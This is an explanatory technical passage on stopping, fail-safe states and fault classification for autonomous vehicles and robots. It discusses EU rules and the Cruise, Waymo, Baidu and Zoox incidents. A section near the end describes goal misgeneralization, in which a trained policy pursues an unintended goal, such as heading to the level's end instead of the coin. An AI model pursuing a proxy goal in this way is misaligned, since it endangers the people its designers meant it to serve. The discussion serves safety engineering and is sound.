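Standards describe ways to build a safe machine, while EU law sets the requirements that manufacturers must meet. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, a machine may generally start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The same applies to restarting after a stop, whatever the cause. Automatic machinery may restart without human intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

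A stop command must take priority over a start command. Releasing the button after an emergency stop must not itself restart the machine but only permit a restart, as in ISO 13850. If a machine needs an operational stop that leaves its actuators powered, which corresponds to stop category 2, its control system must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

The regulation also requires that faults in the hardware or logic of a control system not lead to hazardous situations. Unlike EN 298, it does not list the component faults an assessor must consider. Manufacturers must identify the relevant faults through a risk assessment and can use standards to help them.

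Control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy must meet further requirements. They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. They must record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to maintain its safety. If self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose weights the developers froze before delivery, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

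The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

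Article 15 presents a fail-safe plan as one option and does not require every system to have one. Neither article defines a safe state for a particular product, chooses between stop categories or specifies who may reset the system. A developer who installs a stop button still has to decide what the equipment should do after someone presses it.

These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as certain systems in education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval rules, so Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly to a car's driving policy. The 2024 text applied them to high-risk AI in machinery, but a machine builder needs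 to check how the amended text divides the subject between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

### What a stop and a reset depend on

A burner control can stop safely because a sensor can detect the loss of the flame and closing the valve is the right response. Without a detectable trigger, the 3-second limit in EN 298 would have no starting point. An emergency stop relies on a person noticing the danger in time. In the earlier example of a steering fault, the correction had to begin within about 0.55 seconds, so an emergency stop button would rarely help.

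The designer also has to know which state is safe. ZVEI points out that removing power is wrong if it would release a tool from its clamp. The stop categories are different ways to bring a machine to rest, so none of them helps when the machine is dangerous at rest.

Under ZVEI's requirements, a machine that has shut down because of a dangerous failure must not restart automatically until someone has corrected the fault. If a technician resets a burner without repairing its broken flame sensor, the control locks out again.

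A design mistake may pass this test. For example, the burner program skips its flame check if the thermostat calls for heat at the wrong instant. If another device detects the gas and shuts the burner down, the technician will find no faulty parts, and the reset will work because the timing that triggered the failure has passed.

The driving policy that does not brake for a cyclist carrying a ladder has the same problem. If a person in the car presses a stop button in time, the car can stop, but a reset would return control to the same weights, which a mechanic at the roadside cannot repair. The developers would have to change the policy or restrict where it drives, and then show that the change had not caused new failures elsewhere.

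## When stopping is itself dangerous

A burner is safe once its valve has shut, but an aircraft in flight, a car on a motorway or a robot standing on two legs must stay under control until it reaches a place or posture in which it can safely stop.

### Machines with no safe "off"

An airliner that loses its engines at 10,000 metres can glide for well over 100 kilometres, but only while its flight controls keep working. A small drone with four rotors cannot glide, so cutting its power makes it fall onto whatever is below.

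A two-legged robot needs power even to stand still. Treat it as a rigid pole with all its mass at height h. A small lean θ₀ then grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.9 metres, τ is about 0.3 seconds, and a lean of 1 degree becomes 20 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. Real knees fold when the motors go limp, so a real robot may collapse sooner. If it weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases about 470 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight falling nearly 10 metres. A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, therefore creates a hazard for anyone close by. A category 1 stop gives the robot time to kneel or sit first, provided that its balance control still works.

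A car can stop almost anywhere, but the drivers behind it then have to avoid it. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop. If that driver notices a stationary car only 50 metres ahead and has no room to swerve, they hit it at about 62 km/h.

### Minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped or stable condition an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot complete its trip. The vehicle might stop in a parking bay, on the hard shoulder or, if it can reach nowhere better, in the lane where it was driving.

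Standards disagree about whether a minimal risk condition counts as a safe state. Stolte and colleagues compare a draft of ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on functional insufficiencies, which equates the two terms, with the technical report ISO/TR 4804, which distinguishes them. ISO/TR 4804 defines a safe state as an operating mode that is "reasonably safe", and a minimal risk condition as a condition that the user or the driving system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash.

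The difference matters because the least risky option available can still exceed the risk threshold for a safe state. Suppose a car's main sensor fails in a tunnel. In this invented example, the chance of a serious crash is 1 in 1,000 per minute if the car drives on and 1 in 10,000 if it stops in its lane, and the accepted limit is 1 in a million. Stopping is the better choice, but it still carries 100 times the accepted risk. By the reasoning of Stolte and colleagues, this minimal risk condition would not be a safe state, and the car would be fail-unsafe for that fault in that tunnel.

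Under the draft's wording, an engineer could call the same car fail-safe because it reached the condition its designers intended. ISO/TR 4804 prevents this by requiring a fail-safe driving system to achieve both a safe state and a minimal risk condition.

### A safe route to the stop

The car also has to remain safe on the way there. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for preparing a vehicle for known types of event that occur at unpredictable times, such as a sensor failure or another car cutting in. Each event changes the vehicle's "mode", and each mode has its own set of safe states.

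Let x_k be the state of the car at time step k, including its position and speed. For a given mode, let X_safe be the set of safe states and X_MRC the smaller set of acceptable end states. A control policy is a valid fail-safe policy if there is some finite step K for which

x_k ∈ X_safe for 0 ≤ k ≤ K

x_k ∈ X_MRC for every k ≥ K

The first line excludes a policy that reaches the shoulder by cutting across an occupied lane. The second excludes a policy that never reaches the shoulder, or that reaches it and then rolls back into traffic. Zheng and colleagues define X_MRC as lying inside X_safe, which in effect follows the draft of ISO 21448. An engineer who uses the formula therefore still has to show that a particular stretch of road belongs in the set.

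Sometimes no valid policy exists. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when a fault limits its braking to 4 m/s², and a queue of traffic blocks the road 120 metres ahead. The car needs 112.5 metres to stop, so it will stop in time if its controller detects the fault and begins braking within a quarter of a second. If braking begins later and there is no room to steer around the queue, the car will hit it whatever the controller does. Zheng and colleagues call the set of such states the "inevitable failure set".

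A controller can reduce this danger by planning before it knows what will happen. The review distinguishes reactive methods, which choose a fallback after the controller identifies the new mode, from proactive ones. A proactive planner prepares a branch for each plausible outcome and chooses an immediate action that keeps every branch possible. For example, if a car in the next lane might cut in, the planner picks a speed from which it could still brake or carry on. Zheng and colleagues find that engineers mostly handle internal faults reactively.

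Some fallbacks need little equipment. One project in the review validated a "blind safe stop", which stops a car using only its wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. Other projects assume there is an obstacle in any area that a failed sensor can no longer cover.

The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Most of the methods assume ideal fault detection, but when a sensor slowly drifts out of calibration, there is no clear moment to switch. Many also assume that other road users obey traffic rules, and when they do not, the emergency manoeuvre itself might cause a collision. According to Zheng and colleagues, current designs rarely connect the mathematics to the minimal risk conditions in regulations.

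### Cruise: stopping, then moving off

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026) lists the episode among the failures of American robotaxis.

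Cruise explained the second movement in a recall notice to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the following month. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and it responded to side collisions by pulling out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision.

The design aimed at a fail-safe response, with the roadside as the end state. That is sensible after a scrape between two cars, since a vehicle left in a traffic lane invites another crash. But which states are safe depends on the situation. With a person under the car, any movement is unsafe, so the car was already in the best available end state when it first stopped. The controller left that state because its process model, its representation of what had just happened, was wrong.

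The system detected the collision but misclassified the type of event. It then commanded the wrong manoeuvre, which the actuators carried out correctly.

### Waymo: waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer.

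Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that its cars met dark signals from about noon without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

A small increase in requests can cause long waits. Suppose 20 remote workers each answer two requests a minute. Together they can handle 40 a minute, so at 35 a minute the delays stay short. If requests rise to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. Stopped cars also slow the traffic around them, which can lead to more requests.

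Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that operated in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but judging by Waymo's filing, this is roughly the number of stops, not cars. The authority also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which is consistent with the remaining 4 percent of stops.

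The waiting cars were hard to place in any of the classes. No part had failed, and the cars waited because the software could not determine whether to cross. They stayed powered and held their position until someone answered, which resembles a fail-active response. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

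Waiting protected the car and its passengers from a collision in the intersection, but not people elsewhere who needed the road. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a January hearing, a company representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

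### Baidu: a hundred cars in the road

At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop on major roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, China. Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). A police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said at least 100 cars stopped.

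The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. AP reports that one passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone.

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and reported no injuries. By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also reports several rear-end collisions. An industry insider quoted in FintecDaily's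 *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) similarly thought a safety self-check had probably stopped the cars. No official source has confirmed either explanation.

If the account of the lost connection is right, the designers had anticipated the fault and the cars gave the fail-safe response they were programmed to give, but the result was still dangerous. A car stopped in the fast lane of an elevated road at night exposes its passengers to the kind of collision described in the 80 km/h example, and they have nowhere safe to walk. By the definition in ISO/TR 4804, this could be a minimal risk condition without being a safe state.

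Losing a remote connection does not disable a car's cameras or brakes. A car that could still detect its surroundings and steer might have responded better by driving slowly to the next exit, which would make it fail-degraded for this fault until it could park. The cause has not been disclosed, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether the Wuhan cars still had those abilities.

### When every car stops for the same reason

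Other traffic can usually get past one stalled robotaxi, and safety cases for single vehicles tend to rely on this. But a power cut or a lost connection can stop many cars at once, and each stopped car makes the others harder to reach.

The total time that cars spend stopped doesn't show how many are stopped at once. If 1,000 robotaxis ran all year and each stopped unexpectedly once every 1,000 hours, blocking a lane for ten minutes each time, they would block lanes for a total of 1,460 hours. But on average only one car would stop every hour, so two would rarely be stopped at once. A single event that stopped 100 of them for two hours would add only 200 hours to the total, yet it could close several main roads and require more tow trucks than the city has available.

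This is a common-cause failure, but the cars in a fleet do not protect one another as redundant valves do. The harm comes from the number of cars that take the same action, so the risk of stopping in a traffic lane may be acceptable for the first car but not for the hundredth.

San Francisco had about 1,000 Waymo cars at the time of the power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of immobile cars could block rescuers after an earthquake or during a fire. Such disasters also tend to knock out the traffic lights and phone networks that the cars and their remote helpers rely on, so the cars are most likely to stop when rescuers most need the roads. Wuhan had more than 1,000 driverless Apollo Go cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so the fault there stopped perhaps a tenth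 of them.

Freeing the cars one at a time may not work either, because they can block each other, as some robotaxis did in San Francisco. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, an operator may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if its software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having lost power, which gives cars there more context so that they ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Whether the change makes streets safer depends on how often remote workers used to say no, which Waymo has not reported in its accounts of the outage.

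### The case for cautious stops

A driverless car that is unsure what to do must either wait or guess, and a wrong guess at a dark intersection could kill someone. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a company blog post, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages. The widespread loss of traffic lights also caused gridlock among human drivers, and police directed traffic by hand.

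The crash record supports some of this caution. In a peer-reviewed 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers reported 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers on the same roads. Singh cites Baidu's figure of more than 190 million kilometres driven by Apollo Go without a safety driver, but we can't tell from distance alone how many crashes occurred.

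Crash statistics also leave out much of the harm a stop can do. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance by 40 minutes and the patient's condition worsens as a result, the robotaxi's crash rate stays the same. A service can therefore have an excellent crash record and still need better ways to stop.

### What regulators ask for

California's commission already required robotaxi companies to report "stoppage events", meaning stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that someone would have to review each stop by hand to tell whether the help was necessary. It also told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety issue for the rules then under review.

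City officials disagreed. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo how long its cars had obstructed traffic and how many remote workers it had per car, which largely determines how quickly a backlog forms. SFCTA reports that the company declined to answer. Missy Cummings, a robotics specialist at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how operators use remote assistance.

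A California law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials send a company an electronic boundary around an incident. The company must then direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. A car waiting in a queue for remote assistance might not be able to comply.

China's response was broader. Regulators stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars in April and told local governments to review their safety arrangements, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators began issuing licences again in some cities after an industry-wide review ended in late June, and Apollo Go had returned to some outer districts of Wuhan by August.

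A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, addresses the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网, it would require a car whose connection becomes unstable, or whose remote assistance fails, to complete a reasonable response using its own onboard systems. The draft would therefore make loss of the remote link a covered fault, though the word "reasonable" still leaves the choice of end state to the manufacturer and the regulator.

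An older United Nations rule, UN Regulation No. 157, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver remains available. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² with its hazard lights on. Stopping from 30 m/s this way takes at least 7.5 seconds. Once stopped, the car must not move off without manual input, much as a machine must not restart after an emergency stop until someone resets it. A robotaxi has no driver to provide that input, so its operator has to decide after which stops the car may move off by itself. After the Cruise collision, the car should have stayed where it stopped.

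### Standards for robots that balance

Safety standards for two-legged robots are at an earlier stage. The main standards for industrial robots developed around arms bolted to the floor, for which removing power is usually an acceptable last resort. In 2025 ISO was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", including legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. That year an IEEE study group on humanoid robots also identified stability as one area that needed new standards.

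Such a standard has to specify what a robot should do when someone presses the stop button. Kneeling takes time and needs clear floor, and a robot carrying a heavy box may have to put it down first. Keeping people at a distance is simpler, since a 1.7-metre-tall robot that falls can only hit things within about 1.7 metres, plus the length of any steps it takes as it falls. But this rules out much of the work beside people that companies want to sell these robots for.

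The controlled stop also depends on the robot's balance controller, which in many humanoid robots is now a learned policy. If that policy malfunctions, the robot still has to use it to carry out a command to kneel.

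## What counts as a fault in a learned policy

A driverless car can endanger people even when none of its parts has broken. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Nobody had closed the road with traffic cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker.

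This account comes from Zoox's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox recalled 105 cars because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, and it estimated that all of them had this defect. The notice lists no broken part, and the fields for the cause and for any warning are blank. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event. On 15 July it released new software to every affected car in use on public roads.

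The notice does not state whether a neural network missed the smoke, but a learned component was probably involved, because robotaxis generally use such networks to interpret their sensor data.

### Why the usual definitions do not fit

ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition, but it is hard to say which condition was abnormal in the Zoox case. All 105 cars ran the software that the developers had released. If a network failed to detect the smoke, its weights were probably the ones that training had produced. Smoke is unusual, but it is a condition of the car's surroundings, not of the car.

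The definition of failure as the end of an intended behaviour is also hard to apply to a learned policy. A burner control with a stuck memory cell has lost an ability it had before, but no behaviour ends when a network misses a kind of smoke it never learned to recognise.

A specification that gave the correct output for every input would settle what counts as a fault, but there are too many inputs to cover one by one. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Developers can require a car to avoid emergency scenes, but they cannot list every image of one. If they could write an exact rule for recognising smoke, they would have little reason to train a network to do it.

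Some engineers treat the errors of learned policies as random failures, while others treat them as systematic faults or functional insufficiencies. The choice determines which faults a designer can list as covered, and therefore whether the designer can claim that the controller is fail-safe, fail-active or fail-operational.

### Random failures with a rate

Aircraft safety assessors set a limit on how often a dangerous event may happen, then divide this limit among the parts of a system. By convention, they give such limits only to hardware, and for software they prescribe how rigorously developers must work. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, instead gives a failure probability to a neural network.

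Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft taxiing at an airport. A network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for a "No Entry" sign. A simple program then confirms the sign if the network found it in at least 6 of 12 images. If the program does not confirm a sign that is present, the crew gets no warning. The safety assessment allows this in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. This limit is fairly loose because the system only backs up the pilots, who are supposed to see the sign themselves.

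Pai grants that the network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. The randomness comes from the images. Let Pr(x) be the probability that the network receives image x in service, and let w(x) be 1 if its output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The network's probability of failure is then

Pr(failure) = Σ w(x) Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible images. It is the total probability of the images that the network gets wrong.

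To connect this figure to the limit for a whole sign, Pai treats the 12 results as independent trials, each with a probability p of missing the sign. The program does not confirm the sign if there are 7 or more misses, which happens with probability

Pr(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, this is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The system reaches the limit at about p = 0.124. A network that misses one image in ten is therefore good enough, provided that the misses are independent.

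Pai acknowledges that the misses are not independent. The images come from one camera approaching one sign, so glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In an extreme case, the network might miss all 12 images on one approach in ten and none on the others. It would still miss 10 percent of images, but the crew would get no warning on 10 percent of approaches, which is 500 times the limit.

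Pai defends the independence assumption by saying that engineers use it only to set the requirements. They may not use it to verify that the finished component meets them, and have to test the component with realistic, correlated data. In that test, the network in the extreme case would pass the requirement for single images but fail the one for whole signs.

This answers the objection, but the testing it requires is difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, engineers need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. For a limit of 1 in a billion, such as the one for losing an automatic landing system without warning, they would need about 3 billion.

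The miss rate also depends on the environment, as with the burner's programming mistake. Pai notes that it may change if the images in service drift from those the developers assumed.

If errors are treated as random failures, the design covers a given number of wrong outputs in a stated environment. The sign detector still works with up to 6 missed images out of 12, so a designer could call it fail-operational for those misses. That claim would not cover 12 misses in a row. The designer needs to know how the misses cluster, but not why the network misses a sign.

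### Systematic faults with triggers

The determinism that Pai grants also suggests that the errors are systematic, meaning that only a change to the design or something similar can eliminate them. The Zoox recall fits this description well. Every car had the defect, and a new computer running the same software would have had it too. Zoox fixed it by changing the software.

For another Zoox recall, the cause field in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) states that below 0.5 metres per second, the car may not detect a person lying in certain places right beside it. This describes when the software goes wrong, but not what is wrong inside the software.

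A car that detects people correctly 99.99 percent of the time may still miss a person lying beside its wheel every time. For that person, what triggers the failure matters more than the average failure rate. If engineers find the trigger, they can recreate the situation and check whether a new version of the software handles it.

However, the standard methods for preventing systematic faults do not work well on a network. Developers of conventional software write requirements, trace each one to the code and review the code against it. Nobody can review a single weight against a requirement. Developers can collect more images of smoke and retrain the network, but this may change many weights, including some that affect its response to rain or pedestrians. Correcting an ordinary program can also break something else, but the programmer can usually find which other parts use the changed line.

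The exact trigger is also hard to define. Smoke varies in density, colour and lighting, and a network may detect one cloud but miss another that looks the same to a person. Successive camera images of the same scene also differ slightly, so the network can detect a cloud and then miss it within a second. Engineers can reproduce the error exactly by replaying the recording, but on the road it may look random.

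A designer who accepts this account identifies covered faults by their triggers, such as "smoke that reduces visibility to less than 30 metres". The designer can claim that the car is fail-safe for this trigger if it reliably recognises the smoke and stops in a safe place. The claim covers only the listed triggers, and coverage of even a familiar trigger can be incomplete. Zoox's update improved an existing ability to detect heavy smoke, so its developers had thought of smoke before the car entered the fire scene.

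If a network continues to learn in service, the list may become outdated without any new software release. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) treats systems that learn unsupervised during operation as an additional category of challenges.

### Functional insufficiencies

An engineer can also describe what went wrong without claiming that anything was faulty. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from insufficient specifications and insufficient performance. The specification was insufficient if nobody had specified how a car should respond to a fire scene without cones. If somebody had, but the software could not recognise the scene through the smoke, its performance was insufficient.

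NHTSA (2026) called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes "a functional insufficiency" in a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July, shortly before the Zoox recall. It listed smoke among the conditions that cars had failed to recognise, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The recall notice calls the smoke problem a "defect", the term used in US recall law. A car can therefore have a legal defect without a fault in the ISO 26262 sense.

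ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), combines both approaches by adapting ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions and extending ISO 21448 to handle functional insufficiencies. Its abstract lists insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors as separate sources of risk. One network could have all three. A decaying memory cell might change a weight, a programming mistake might swap red and blue in every image, and the network might miss smoke even when its memory and images are correct.

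ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on awareness of the vehicle's surroundings, so it does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO/PAS 8800 does cover such a controller. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI system that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors.

The term "functional insufficiency" is useful mainly because it covers gaps in the specification, which are common when developers train a policy because they cannot write down the rules. But the term does not fit the fail-safe and fail-operational classes. In the taxonomy of Stolte and colleagues, a car that has no fault but drives into a fire scene would count as "operational", as would the steering that was too weak for the wet bend.

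One solution is to list the conditions a design covers instead of the faults it covers. ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that can set off hazardous behaviour. A designer could claim that the car stops safely when such a condition occurs, without having to find a mistake in the network. This list would resemble a list of triggers for systematic faults, but it could also include conditions missing from the original specification.

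Neither list includes conditions that nobody has discovered. Under ISO 21448, developers should search for such conditions through analysis, testing and observation in service. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends deriving safety requirements partly from insufficiencies found during operation. Zoox did this only after a car had entered the fire scene.

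Developers also have to decide how much risk from undiscovered conditions is acceptable, so they again need a rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI component. It argues that this conversion is not available for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under certain conditions but may ask a human to take over. Pai could use a small fault tree to derive a limit for missed signs, but in ordinary traffic, whether a missed object leads to an injury depends on many more circumstances.

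ISO acknowledges that the range of applications and the pace of change make detailed requirements impossible for now. ISO/PAS 8800 instead gives principles for arguing that a particular AI system is safe, and ISO lists the document as due for revision.

A list of conditions is more useful than a rate for assigning a class, because a class describes how a system responds to a specific condition. A rate is better for estimating the risk from everything not on the list.

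### Identical copies and diverse designs

Voting among identical copies of a policy does not protect against the policy's mistakes. If one copy misses smoke in an image, all the other copies that receive the same image will miss it too.

Designers can try to avoid shared mistakes by commissioning several different programs for the same task. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without cooperating. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

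Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But 1,255 of the inputs caused at least two programs to fail, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if the programs failed independently. Two of the inputs caused eight programs to fail.

Some students made similar mistakes, partly because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Professional programmers might have made fewer mistakes, and another task might have given different numbers. The experiment shows that designers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separately written programs, although two different programs can still catch many of each other's errors.

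A model by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explains why. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If E denotes the average over all inputs, the probability that two separately written programs both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Suppose half of all programs fail on the hardest 1 percent of inputs, and none fail on the rest. On average, one program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs, and two fail together on 0.25 percent. If failures were independent, two would fail together on 0.0025 percent of inputs, which is 100 times lower.

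Networks can also fail on the same inputs, particularly if they are trained on similar data. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2022) compared image classifiers and found that their errors became less correlated as their training methods differed more. Combining two networks that each classified about 76.5 percent of images correctly raised accuracy to 83.4 percent, which still left about one image in six misclassified.

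Errors may also become more alike as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

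These figures come from image classifiers and language models, so they cannot be used as β values for a driving policy. But a shared wrong answer is especially harmful in a vote, because voting relies on agreement to identify the right answer.

Different sensors may help more than different networks. Thick smoke can blind a camera but affects radar much less, so if one channel uses a camera and the other uses radar, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by deliberately different methods, replacing the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two difficulties. The covariance can be zero or negative, so two such programs might fail together less often than independence predicts.

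Diversity also creates disagreements between correct policies. One policy may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right. Both choices may be safe, but a voter that averages the two steering commands would send the car straight into the obstacle. If the voter shuts down the channels whenever they differ, the car may stop unnecessarily. A designer who wants to treat a disagreement as a fault therefore has to specify how much two correct policies may differ.

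### A policy that pursues the wrong goal

A policy can also be highly competent at something its developers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to play a video game in which it scored by collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the network usually ran past the obstacles to the right end and ignored the coin.

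The scoring rule correctly rewarded collecting the coin. But during training, "collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" produced the same behaviour and score, so the score could not distinguish between them. The network avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but headed for the wrong place.

A driving policy could do something similar if every emergency scene in its training data had traffic cones around it. The policy might learn to avoid cones rather than emergency scenes. It would then pass any test that used cones, but drive smoothly into a fire scene without them. Nothing in the Zoox notice shows that this happened in June, but it can be hard to tell a wrong goal from poor perception by watching a car.

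Checks for malfunction would find nothing wrong with such a policy. Even differently designed networks trained on the same recordings might produce the same outputs, because they would all have learned the same error from the cones.

The accounts of error are also hard to apply to this policy. Its measured error rate is zero if every test scene has cones, but that rate doesn't measure how it performs in scenes without them. An engineer could call the misleading training data a systematic fault, or call the policy's behaviour a functional insufficiency. Under either label, engineers can add "an emergency scene without cones" to the list of covered conditions, but only after someone has realised what the policy learned. Until then, the designer could sincerely describe the policy as free of faults.

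Existing standards give limited guidance on this problem. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, or whether a system acts as people intend. The paper finds the current solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 incomplete for vehicles that use large language models.

### How standards classify AI elements

Some AI elements avoid these difficulties. If a network has two inputs with 1,000 possible values each, engineers can check its output for all one million combinations. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) therefore sorts AI elements by technology class and by use.

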